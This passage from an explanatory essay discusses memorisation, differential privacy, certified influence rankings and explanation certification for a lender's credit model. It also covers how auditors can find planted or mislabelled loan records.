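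It is uncertain how much of this applies to a lender. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets. In Feldman's theory, a model also loses less accuracy by not memorising when labels are unreliable. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, so one beekeeper's default is weak evidence about the next beekeeper. A lender may therefore lose little accuracy by using a stable model. Image and text models would probably lose more, because their labels are cleaner and their rare cases more varied. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help with new combinations of rare features.

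### Explanations that name training examples

Some explanations are supposed to depend on single records. A lender might show an applicant the most similar past loan, or use influence functions to find the loans that contributed most to a refusal. Data valuation assigns a value to each record, for example to pay the people or companies that supplied it.

A differentially private method can almost never name a real loan. Suppose a method names only loans in its data. Without loan i in the data, the probability of naming it is zero, so with loan i the definition allows at most

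e^ε · 0 + δ = δ

For n loans, the probability of naming any of them is at most nδ. With 100,000 loans and OpenDP's recommended δ of 2^−50, this bound is less than one in ten billion.

An explanation can name a training example and still satisfy average-case stability, which can allow the explanation to change when that one example is removed. If the method returns the most similar past loan by a fixed measure of distance, removing any other loan leaves the answer unchanged. An influence ranking has no such guarantee, because removing any loan can change the model and therefore every score.

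Influence methods also have little to detect in a privately trained model. At ε = 0.3, no record can change the expected value of a prediction between 0 and 1 by as much as 0.15, so none of the strong pairs that Feldman and Zhang found could exist in a model trained that way. In the lender's private logistic regression, one loan moves the weights by at most 0.002, while the privacy noise moves them by about 0.085.

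An influence method would still rank the training loans for such a model, because it computes its scores from the finished parameters and the training data. The loan ranked first may have had almost no effect on the decision. The model's privacy guarantee also wouldn't cover a published ranking, because computing the ranking uses the loans again.

### Certified influence rankings

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, from December 2025, gives bounds on how far influence scores can move when the data change. It uses TRAK, a fast influence method for neural networks. Let g(z) be the gradient of the network's output for example z with respect to its parameters, and let Q be the average of g(z)g(z)ᵀ over the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The influence of training example i on input x is

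g(x)ᵀ Q⁻¹ g(i)

If the training data shift by a distance of at most r, the method gives this score a margin of r·L on each side, where

L = 2 · √s(x) · √s(i) · R and s(z) = g(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ g(z)

R is the largest value of √s(z) in the training data. The method certifies a ranking of two scores when their intervals don't overlap.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the method certified 68.7% of ranking pairs, while an analysis based on ordinary Euclidean distance certified none. Inverting Q greatly magnifies small changes in directions where the data vary little. The method's distance measure counts such changes as large, which reduced L from 77 million to 1 million.

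The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the same change in the data can have a different size under the two measures, so an equal r doesn't mean equal protection. The certified share also falls as r grows, so 68.7% means little without the value of r.

The certificate keeps the trained parameters and the gradients fixed and covers only the effect of new data on Q, so it doesn't show that the ranking would survive retraining. The experiment also trained only the last layer, with 5,130 parameters, of a network already trained on ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang had tried a similar shortcut, retraining only the last layer of a network, but it failed completely to detect memorised examples. This suggests that most memorisation happens in earlier layers.

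The intervals also have technical gaps. They use a linear approximation that ignores terms of order r². For very unusual inputs, the algorithm caps s(x) at twice the largest value in the training data. This narrows the interval, so the bound no longer holds for those inputs, even though the cap is described as conservative.

### Can a certificate for predictions do the job?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026) that a lender cannot always rely on certifying only its model's predictions, even though they are easier to test than explanations. Suppose the application form has a box for customers of a partner bank, and nobody in the test data has ticked it. Two models are identical except that one gives the box a weight of 5. They produce the same scores on all the test data, so their accuracy and any other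 statistic computed from those scores are also the same. But their gradients differ, and their decisions may also differ once the partner bank's customers apply.

A second theorem covers features that are nearly always zero. In simulations, the two models differed by less than 0.005 on a standard measure of prediction reliability, while the difference between their explanations stayed near 0.4. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires information about how the model computes its answers.

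Explanations don't always supply that information. If the SHAP baseline also leaves the box empty, SHAP never runs the model with the box ticked and gives identical attributions for both models. An auditor who can't see the weights could still submit an invented application with the box ticked and compare the scores. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only checks based on ordinary test data. It is therefore as much a reason to test unusual inputs as to certify explanations.

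Uniform stability bounds the change in the prediction for every possible application, including those with the box ticked. Proving it therefore avoids the problem for SHAP with a fixed baseline, but gradients need a separate proof.

The theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues is about how closely a model's explanation matches that of a trusted reference model, while a one-record certificate is about how much the explanation changes when one record is removed. The two properties are related when an attacker creates the hidden weight by planting records. Ten planted loans can change any weight in the lender's logistic regression by at most 0.02. If an employee edits the weight in the finished model instead, a certificate about the training data doesn't apply.

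### What each reader should ask for

An applicant needs an explanation that is true of the model used to assess them, so faithfulness should come first. If a refusal depends heavily on one similar past loan, the applicant could contest it on that basis, perhaps because their circumstances are different. But the past borrower wants that loan kept hidden. The lender can resolve this conflict only by training a model that depends less on single loans. It should then publish the model's accuracy for small groups beside ε, because those groups may lose the most accuracy.

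An auditor looking for a planted or mislabelled record needs the explanation to depend on individual records, and a certificate limits that dependence. In the CIFAR-10 experiment on certified rankings, the researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by s(z). The top 20% contained 94.1% of the mislabelled images. An auditor who inspected those 10,000 images would find about 4,700 errors, far more than by checking the same number at random. However, random label errors are easier to find than records that an attacker has designed to look ordinary.

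Differential privacy doesn't prevent this search, because it restricts what the lender releases, not what an internal auditor can see. The auditor should search the data before private training and keep the results confidential. If the lender then deletes suspicious loans, the deletion rule becomes part of the training procedure, and the privacy proof has to cover it because one loan can affect which others look suspicious.

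A one-record certificate is a weak test of a finding, so scientists should also test the finding on resampled data or, preferably, fresh data. If the explanation includes privacy noise, they should also check how often a new draw of the noise would change the finding. None of these checks can establish a cause, which usually takes an experiment or further assumptions.

Developers can learn most from the records that break a certificate. Feldman and Zhang's method estimates the influence of every loan from the same set of models. If training on all the loans takes one minute, 2,000 trainings on 70% of them would take about 23 hours, while leaving out each loan in turn would take 69 days. The standard error for a prediction between 0 and 1 would be at most about 0.05. This is too large to check a τ of 0.002, but small enough to find loans with a strong effect, which the developer can then confirm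 by retraining.

The developer can correct or delete loans that turn out to be errors. For a genuine rare case, it is better to collect more examples like it. With ten more loans to beekeepers, the model could learn about beekeepers without depending so heavily on any one loan.
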